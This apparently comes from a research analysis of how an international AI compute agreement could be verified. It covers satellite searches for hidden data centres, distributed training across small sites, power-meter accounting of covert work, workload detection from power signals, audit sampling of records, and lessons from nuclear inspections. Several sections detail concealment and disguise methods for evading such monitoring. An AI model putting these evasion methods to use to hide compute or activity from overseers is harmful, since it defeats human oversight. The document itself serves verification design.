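Koopmanschap and Barten assess the detection of data centres at four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of their data-centre counts come from a 2023 survey of the industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. In the table, they assume that nobody is hiding the site.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
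| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Only the largest data centres and industrial plants |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus crypto mines, smelters and chip factories |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
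| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings |

The range for 10 MW is a 70% interval and is probably too low, because the survey missed many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves, and it predates most of the recent construction. Cryptocurrency mines add considerably to the number of look-alikes. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

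At 1,000 H100e, the look-alikes include many buildings unrelated to computing. Central chillers serve only 3% of the roughly 5.9 million US commercial buildings, but that is still more than 170,000 buildings. At 100 H100e, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning units found on 43% of US commercial buildings, so even a perfect photograph would not help much.

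Drones and aircraft can photograph buildings from closer up and from the side, but they face the same problem when there is nothing distinctive to see. They also need access to the country's airspace, so satellites are the only one of these methods that works without the country's consent.

The smaller sites are still large enough to matter under a strict agreement. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100e passes 10^24 operations in about 23 days, and one of 100 H100e in just under eight months. The same clusters would take decades or centuries to reach 10^27 operations, so under limits set at that level, the sites worth worrying about are mostly ones that satellites can see.

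### Searching 30,000 sites for three hidden ones

In a national search, deciding which alarms to follow up is harder than buying enough images. At the lowest commercial price FAS quotes, about $15 per square kilometre, one set of images covering all of China would cost roughly $144 million. Sharper images cost much more, but a government could start with free images and buy the sharper ones only for places of interest.

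Suppose inspectors have 30,000 candidate sites, the upper end of the estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW, and three of them contain hidden AI clusters. Their classifier flags all three, but also 1% of the innocent sites. The number of false alarms is

29,997 × 0.01 ≈ 300,

so the chance that any given alarm is correct is

3 ÷ (3 + 300) ≈ 1%.

Inspectors would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. If they searched only the 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, the same classifier would produce only about 13 false alarms. Nearly one alarm in five would then be correct if all three hidden clusters were that large.

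A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for this task. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. If the candidates are mostly ordinary data centres, a classifier that recognises data centres well will flag most of them. A register would not remove these ordinary data centres from the list, since an owner with no AI chips would have no cluster to declare.

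A second test would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If electricity records also produced false alarms at 1% of innocent sites, only about three of the 300 false alarms would remain, and half the remaining sites would be undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power use as independent for this reason. But a refrigerated warehouse has both large chillers and a steady load, so a false alarm on one test makes a false alarm on the other more likely. If the second test also flagged a quarter of the first test's false alarms, 75 would remain, and only about 4% of the remaining sites would be undeclared data centres.

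Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting all 300 sites, but at the rate of past nuclear inspections this would take nearly 17 years. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

Narrowing the list of candidates first would make more sense. Baker and colleagues suggest collecting records from the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, and consider satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. In Epoch AI's Mississippi search, a news report had similarly narrowed the area to one county before anyone looked at an image. If a tip cut the 30,000 candidates to 100 in one region, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm.

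### What deliberate concealment changes

All of these figures assume an ordinary data centre whose owner isn't trying to hide it. A government that wanted to hide one could put the chips in an existing industrial complex or underground, and could generate its own electricity so that no utility had a record of it. The site would still give off heat, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for finding concealed sites for that reason. However, a site next to a power station or steelworks would have many other sources of heat around it.

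Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even from an underground site. But they have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country, and the owner can dampen the vibration. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could forbid interference with remote sensing. Some ways of hiding a site would then themselves violate the treaty, though the ban would not make the site visible.

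Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their upper bound on any hidden cluster, on the order of a million H100e, is based on chips without a known owner, not on images. They say concealment needs much more research, so their range is best treated as an informed guess.

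If the estimate is roughly right, the uncertain range includes clusters that could break every limit in the draft agreements, even the loosest, as well as smaller ones that could realistically break only the stricter limits. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at half speed would reach 10^27 operations in about 234 days. With 10,000 H100e at the same speed, the run would take more than six years, by which time newer hardware and methods would probably have made it pointless.

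### Training spread over many sites

A project can spread its chips across several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data over very fast links. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work on their own and combine their results only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection can carry the traffic between sites.

Spreading a training run over a few very large sites would do little to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, each of which would be easy to see from space. A run spread over many small sites would be harder to detect. Ten sites of 10,000 H100e each would together have as much hardware as one site of 100,000, but each would be only just large enough for satellites to detect reliably.

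So far, no published training run over the internet has come close to the size of the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the biggest internet runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. Rahman's 2026 example, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23, less than half the 10^24 limit in the strictest proposed ban. But internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At that pace, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the limit within about three months.

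Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that developers using it are unlikely to catch up this decade because they won't be able to gather enough chips. This forecast offers limited reassurance for a treaty because it concerns small companies and volunteer networks, whereas a government planning a covert project might already own the chips.

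Splitting a training run across sites also makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI's rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate what a run would cost if every site stayed below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100e. In the simulator, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. Rahman puts the hardware cost at $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26, so the last tenfold increase in compute raises the cost more than 120-fold.

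Rahman's conclusion that such a network could produce models as capable as today's best seems too strong. Small sites restrict the size of the model, which wastes much of the extra training. Rahman estimates that the run of 10^26 operations would give a model only about as good as a well-designed conventional run of 2 × 10^25, and xAI used roughly 25 times that smaller amount for Grok 4. The simulator also extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 groups of chips to networks with up to 250 times as many. Its estimates for smaller runs are more convincing, and those runs are large enough to break the strictest limits.

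Satellites would have almost no chance of finding sites this small, and experts disagree about whether network traffic would reveal them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns, but says a competent adversary might evade detection. Rahman thinks this monitoring would barely work. Both favour limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. Rahman estimates that this would raise the hardware cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

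Extra sites make a hidden project easier to expose because each one needs people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of doing so. With 20 people, the chance of at least one report is 2%, but with 5,000 it is more than 99%. The real chances are not independent, since fear of the same government could keep everyone quiet, but the number of people still makes a large difference. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a network would have tens of thousands of sites and argues that its operators could never be sure everyone would stay silent.

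That argument is persuasive for very large training runs but much weaker near 10^24 operations, where Rahman's estimates imply only a handful of sites that a small team could look after. Finding one site could expose the others, but with some newer methods, training can continue after losing a few groups of chips, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against private developers but poorly against governments, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach or protect insiders in another.

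## Measuring unreported work inside declared data centres

A data centre can contain hidden compute even after inspectors have counted its chips, because the chips may do more work than the owner reports. To check for this, inspectors need what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which means estimating all the work the chips did and checking that the declared work explains nearly all of it.

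Unreported work is hard to measure mainly because chips rarely run at peak speed. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, hardware and software. Suppose the owner of a site with 100,000 H100e reports 40% use, but the true figure is 50%. The unreported work equals that of 10,000 H100e running at peak speed, as much as the smallest undeclared site that satellites can reliably find.

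The chips have built-in counters that record how busy they are, but the owner controls the hardware and software that produce those readings. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem, and inspectors could add one to an existing site. Baker and colleagues warn that keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

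### Why energy use does not fix the amount of work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading can rule out. In its set-up, the inspectors trust the meter, while the operator controls the programs, the data and the chip's settings, and declares a certain amount of work. The paper assumes that the declared work took place and that the meter is perfect, so the only unknown is how much extra work the chip could have done.

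β denotes the largest amount of hidden work that the power reading cannot rule out, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform at full speed over the same period. A β of 0.1 means that hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity could go unnoticed.

Inspectors cannot calculate the number of operations from total energy use alone, because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format (8-bit or 16-bit, for example), the values in the calculation, where the data are stored in memory and the chip's voltage. Measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so one joule could power between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations. The number format accounts for most of this range.

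Even for declared work verified as 16-bit, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two. The power the chip uses when it isn't calculating also varies. Inspectors therefore have to allow for the most energy an honest operator might have used. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip, so β is the smaller of two limits:

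energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_cov × C_max)

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE₀ | Uncertainty about energy not spent on calculation | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
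| C_max | Most operations possible in the declared format | 312 trillion per second × length of the period |
| γ | Peak speed of the hidden work's format, relative to the declared format | 2 for 8-bit hidden work |

The first part of the energy limit grows with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about the energy it used. The second part comes to about 0.26 whatever the declared work. The time limit shrinks as h grows, because a busier machine has less time left over. The worst case is where the two limits meet:

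energy limit = 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

### What the A100 results would mean for a large site

For a declared site of 100,000 H100e, a β of 1.16 would correspond to 116,000 H100e of hidden work. This exceeds the site's declared size because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and β counts each as one operation. The hidden work would take up 58% of the site's chip time.

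That 58% is all the time the declared work leaves free, so in the worst case the meter gives no tighter limit than a count of free chip time. The same is true at any site that declares more than 42% use. Power readings help more at lightly used sites. At 10% declared use, the energy limit is about 0.47, compared with a time limit of 1.8.

The researchers made the β of 1.16 deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same moment, though nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve this. They also used Nvidia's published peak speeds, and β falls to 0.91 with the speeds their own programs reached. They think 8-bit training is unlikely to produce a leading model, and β is 0.66 if the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers.

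To find out how much of this room an operator could use in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs with runs that did extra work but used about the same energy. The largest amount of extra work that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, or 41,000 H100e at the example site, and one repeat came within 1% of triggering the alarm. The declared work in that test used about 0.22 of capacity, and at that level the formula gives a limit of 0.72. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

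Further checks and assumptions can reduce β considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | β | Hidden work at a site of 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the power meter and check the declared number format | 1.16 | 116,000 H100e |
| They re-run the declared work to measure its energy use, and know the chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | 34,000 H100e |
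| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model workloads | 0.071 | 7,100 H100e |
| Overhead power stays within the range of a chip already in use | 0.059 | 5,900 H100e |

The second row depends on inspectors independently confirming the clock speed, because the energy an operation uses changes with that speed. No method for doing this is ready for use, and without one, re-running the declared work leaves β at about 1. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but they have not tested this.

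The third row is an assumption about the hidden work, not something inspectors would measure. The 0.51 picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. The tested language-model workloads used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy would allow at most about a fifth as many operations. That lower count is probably more realistic for a real violation, but other useful work might need less energy than the two workloads tested.

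The H100e figures only illustrate the scale. All the measurements come from A100s, a chip two generations older than the B200, and most of them from a single card. The researchers read energy use from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty. The researchers give no formula for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide work among thousands of chips.

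Even if the lowest figure did carry over, it would be far too high for a strict agreement. Hidden work using 5,900 H100e would pass 10^24 operations in two days, although it would need more than five years to reach 10^27. To rule out 10^24 hidden operations over 100 days at this site, inspectors would need a β of about 0.001, a fiftieth of the best result in the table.

### Recognising the kind of work

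Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. This matters for a site whose owner has declared that it will not train models, because any amount of training there would contradict the declaration.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a GPU's supply current can reveal undeclared work. Kimpson recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 drew during permitted work, then fitted a model that flags anything different, so the model needs no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

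That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip but would be too high for inspectors to check every alarm separately at a large site. If 100,000 chips each had such a sensor and Kimpson's false-alarm rate held for all of them, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could instead look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would affect thousands of them.

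The method also depends on the original recording. If the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, which produces a regular rhythm in the building's power use. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

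They also tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Small training experiments suggest that this disguise would also require roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. The results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them with readings from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

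Classifiers that use the chips' own telemetry, such as power and memory readings, also lose accuracy when workloads are disguised. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy overall but 43% to 87% on the hardest cases.

None of these methods would help much at a site where training is allowed. Inspectors would expect to see training there and would need to know whether the owner had done more of it than reported.

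### Re-running a random sample of the records

The calculation of β assumes that the declared work happened. Inspectors can test this by re-running part of it. The owner records the inputs and results of each piece of work, along with any other details, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the record. The inspectors then choose records at random, repeat the work on computers they trust and compare the results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the owner must seal the records this way before anyone draws the sample.

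If inspectors re-run a share f of the records and k of the records are false, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this gives

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A random 0.1% sample of records has about a 10% chance of including at least one false record if there are 100 of them, and about a 95% chance if there are 3,000. The total number of records doesn't affect these chances, but it determines how many records must be re-run. A 0.1% sample requires 1,000 re-runs for a million records and a million re-runs for a billion.

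Sampling is much more likely to catch a hidden run if each record covers less work. A run of 10^24 operations, which keeps 234 H100e busy for 100 days, amounts to about 560,000 hours of work by one H100. If each record covered one of those hours, hiding the run would take about 560,000 false records, and a 0.1% sample would almost certainly include hundreds of them. If each record covered a day's work by 1,000 chips, hiding the run would take about 23 false records, and the same sample would have a 2.3% chance of including one.

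Re-running 0.1% of the work at a site of 100,000 H100e would take about 100 H100e if the inspectors' chips were equally efficient. In practice it would take more, because repeating one step of a training run can mean starting from an earlier saved copy of the model and working forward. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but in a third, where the false steps looked normal, it took 38% longer than plain random sampling.

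Re-running honestly reported work can also give slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors had to accept approximate matches, an operator could blame a suspicious difference on rounding.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that this excuse is largely avoidable. Re-runs matched exactly when the records included the chip model, the software versions and settings, and the number of requests the chip was handling together, except in a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced results from four Nvidia chip models in software on an ordinary processor. Those tests covered running finished models, but Xia and colleagues got exact matches for 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, a form of additional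 training.

Software emulation would let inspectors avoid relying on the other side's chips, but it is very slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000 times. At that rate, emulating even 0.1% of a site's work would take ten times the site's own capacity, so inspectors would need real chips for most checks.

Some mismatches would still have innocent causes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for sampling on the grounds that a party that must stay hidden has to avoid being caught even once. But it also notes that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspectors' software.

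Suppose 100,000 chips each produce one record an hour, and one honest record in 10,000 fails to match. Over 100 days, a 0.1% sample would contain about 24 innocent mismatches. A thousand false records would add only one more on average, which inspectors could easily dismiss as another fault. The 560,000 false records in the earlier example would add about 560, too many to overlook. Inspectors and owners would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Cankaya proposes that the owner disclose more information at each stage until the cause is clear.

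Sampling also cannot find work that has no record. To address this, Cankaya proposes network taps, devices that capture the data moving in and out of the servers and give inspectors evidence the owner did not write. Baker and colleagues caution that tapping all the traffic between individual chips would require changes to the hardware around them. Taps farther from the chips would be easier to add, but they would record less traffic from work that stayed within a group of chips.

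## What past arms control shows about finding hidden programmes

A compute agreement would require checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors have long had to do both, and their successes and failures are the best available evidence on how often a determined government gets caught and how long it takes.

### How the IAEA sets its detection goals

The IAEA starts with the amount of nuclear material it aims to detect, called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235.

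The time allowed for detecting a diversion of nuclear material depends on how fast a country could turn it into bomb parts. That takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA therefore aimed to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA based these goals on the worst case, in which the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

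The 2001 glossary also gives two standard detection probabilities for material accounting, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and usually caps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. Inspectors choose a probability in advance and calculate how many items to check. Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical items and a thief must take ten to get a significant quantity. A 90% chance of noticing at least one loss requires checking about 206 items, and a 20% chance requires only 22, using the same formula as for sampling work records in a data centre. These probabilities apply to noticing missing items in a declared store, not to finding a secret plant. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in several countries in the early 1990s, the IAEA began to look at each country as a whole. It now sets its targets country by country after studying the routes by which that country could get bomb material.

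A compute agreement could copy this approach, with one important change. The time needed to make a bomb depends mainly on the form of the material, but the time needed to finish a training run depends on how many chips the cheater has. At half speed, 10^24 operations take about 23,400 H100e-days, so inspectors who want to catch a run before it ends need

days between checks < 23,400 ÷ cluster size in H100e.

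Monthly checks would be frequent enough only for clusters smaller than about 780 H100e. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, they would be enough for clusters of up to 780,000 H100e, slightly more than the largest data centre in the world had in May 2026.

### Six hidden programmes

The next table compares six cases, five nuclear and one biological. The start dates are approximate. Each delay is the time from the programme's start until outsiders had firm evidence of it. In Syria's case, they had that evidence a year before the public heard of the programme.

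| Case | Start | Exposed | Delay | What revealed it | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Late 1981 | May to July 1991 | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war, aided by reconnaissance images and intelligence | Twice-yearly visits to declared buildings, then very broad powers from 1991 |
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | May 1992 | By November 1992 | About 6 months | Samples that did not match the accounts, then satellite images | Declared sites, but not two suspected waste stores |
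| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | An Iranian opposition group | Other sites only |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence, and a letter from Iran | Other sites only, until October 2009 |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs from inside the building | None until 2008, after Israel had bombed it |
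| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | About 16 years | A defector | The treaty provided for no inspections |

Routine inspection failed worst in Iraq. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates the formal decision to enrich uranium secretly to late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. The IAEA visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year, but the declared buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*), and Iraq was doing secret enrichment work elsewhere on it.

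Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, describes how inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret uranium enrichment after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the first team noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not fit that explanation. After the team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for separating uranium. Inspectors later chased down and photographed a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. The UK's Iraq Inquiry records that on 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods but still called its programme "peaceful". Iraq also declared nearly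 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

Iraq held a good deal back even under some of the most intrusive inspections ever carried out. Albright describes how Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995. It also emerged that Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 to build a bomb from the highly enriched uranium that the IAEA was inspecting. Four years of inspections had not uncovered that plan.

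Inspectors did far better in North Korea, because they had something to measure. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and it sent the IAEA its first inventory on 4 May. The IAEA combined a material balance with chemical analysis. The plutonium North Korea declared did not match the nuclear waste it presented, and the IAEA's analysis suggested that there was more plutonium. American satellite images then showed two structures missing from the inventory, both of a type used to store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, North Korea had hidden them with planted trees and other camouflage.

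The IAEA had inspected sites in Iran since the mid-1970s (IAEA 2003), but an opposition group revealed the nuclear site at Natanz in August 2002. The US government publicly confirmed it that December, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA then found that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without declaring it, according to excerpts in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*. The import had gone undeclared for about 12 years.

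In the public record of these cases, satellite images mostly helped to confirm or follow up leads from other sources. People with inside knowledge mattered more. Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain, exposed the scale of the Soviet programme, and Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the Syrian building. Baker and colleagues rely on people for three of their six layers of verification: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call the effectiveness of all three unclear, and the historical cases support this judgement, because insiders exposed several programmes but often after many years.

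### What the delays suggest

The average delay in the table is about six years. It rises to nearly nine if the delay for Natanz is counted from 1985, when Iran, by its own later account, decided to develop centrifuges. Both averages are valid, because finding a particular building is a different task from finding a programme, which can exist for a long time before it needs a large building.

If outsiders had the same chance of exposing a programme each year, an average delay of six to nine years would imply an annual chance of roughly 11% to 15%. The chance of exposure during a 100-day training run would be only 3% or 4%. If a covert project first spent two years building a data centre, the chance of exposure before the run ended would rise to between 23% and 31%. Six cases from other technologies are too few for a precise estimate, but they are a reason to doubt any plan that depends on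 finding a secret site within months.

A long delay in detection did less damage in Iraq than it would with AI, because enriching uranium is slow. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment, and that after ten years inspectors found no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Albright estimates that the Tarmiya enrichment plant would have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest. Iraq's crash programme to build a bomb was more like an illicit training run, because Iraq already had the highly enriched uranium. It planned to finish a bomb in six months, about the time between two routine inspections, but was several months behind schedule when the bombing began in January 1991.

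The Iraqi case also gives a rough idea of how often insiders leak usable evidence. Albright cites a 1993 CIA judgement that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. If half that number knew about the secret work for ten years, they had 35,000 person-years in which to leak it. Thorne writes that before the war there had been press speculation but no hard information. If no leak in that time produced usable evidence, the rate of such leaks was probably below about one per 12,000 person-years.

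In the earlier example of a hidden network of data centres, each insider had a 0.1% chance of reporting it. At that rate, 3,500 insiders would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one report. Iraq was an unusually frightening place to be a whistleblower, and some leaks may have reached intelligence agencies without becoming public. But a government running a covert AI project could be just as frightening, and it would need far fewer people. The full scale of the Soviet biological programme, which by most accounts employed tens of thousands, stayed secret for well over a decade.

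### Programmes missing from the record

A table of exposed programmes leaves out every programme that nobody exposed, and this survivorship bias makes detection look both faster and more reliable than it is. Imagine that outsiders have a 5% chance each year of exposing a programme, and that governments abandon any programme still secret after 15 years. Outsiders would expose

1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 54%

of the programmes, after an average of about seven years. A historian who saw only those cases would get an average close to the one in the table, and might infer a detection rate of 14% a year when the true rate was 5%. The historian would also have no trace of the other 46%.

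South Africa came close to being one of those missing cases. It built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993 (Kelley 2023, *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*). Other governments had been suspicious since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the full story might never have come out if South Africa had not revealed how many weapons it had made. South Africa had not yet joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built the devices, so the programme was secret but did not breach that treaty.

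Outsiders can also find a programme and still miss an important part of it. Kelley, who took part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes that Western intelligence agencies knew a good deal about Libya's dealings with the nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, everyone was surprised to learn that it had also received drawings and instructions for a bomb.

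Other biases instead make detection look worse than it was. Intelligence agencies often know about a site well before they say so in public, so measuring to the public announcement exaggerates the delay. American officials, for example, said they had been watching Fordow for years before it was announced in September 2009. The table also leaves out governments that never started a programme because they expected to be caught. Nobody knows how many there were, so we can't say whether the record as a whole understates or overstates how well inspections work.

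The historical record is also a poor guide to false alarms, because writers collect cases of cheating more often than mistaken accusations. Iraq is an example of both. By 2003, Kelley writes, the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme of any kind, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway, citing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's earlier deception probably made its true denial harder to believe. FAS points out that an IAEA finding of "no indication" of banned activity in Iraq did not establish that none existed, and no inspector can prove a negative for a whole country. A government that had once hidden chips would have the same difficulty convincing others that it had stopped.

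### What follows detection

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, get around or absorb the reaction. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews his argument in light of later cases.

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study by Ikle (1960), considered four possible consequences for a violator: world opinion, a political reaction in the injured country, military steps that restore the balance that would have existed without a treaty, and steps that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion "because memory is so short". He also thought that merely restoring the balance would deter poorly, because a cheater would gain an advantage if undetected and, if caught, would be no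 worse off than without a treaty. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Going further would deter better, but the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

The Security Council responded forcefully when Iraq's hidden programme was exposed. It set deadlines, and inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment, according to FAS. However, Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, so the case is weak evidence of how governments would treat a violator they had not defeated.

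North Korea shows how a violator can withstand exposure. In a meeting that began on 30 November 1992, the IAEA's Director General pressed North Korea's atomic energy minister for samples from the two suspected sites, and the minister replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit. North Korea then rejected a formal demand for a special inspection, a demand the IAEA's board endorsed on 25 February 1993. The response was threatened sanctions and then a 1994 deal with the United States. Roberts notes that the American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring it about. But ten years after North Korea's original declaration, the IAEA still could not verify it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) lists North Korean violations of six sets of commitments between 1992 and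 2009.

A harsh response can also make the next programme harder to find. Albright reports that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran Iraq's enrichment effort, told inspectors the effort could not have gone ahead without Israel's 1981 attack on the reactor. After the attack, Iraq decided to keep any work outside IAEA inspection as secret as possible.

Iklé's problem is probably worse for a compute agreement. Inspectors could destroy Iraq's magnets, but a government that finishes an illegal training run can copy the model onto ordinary storage drives, and nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy. If the other side responded only by resuming its own training, the cheater would keep its lead.

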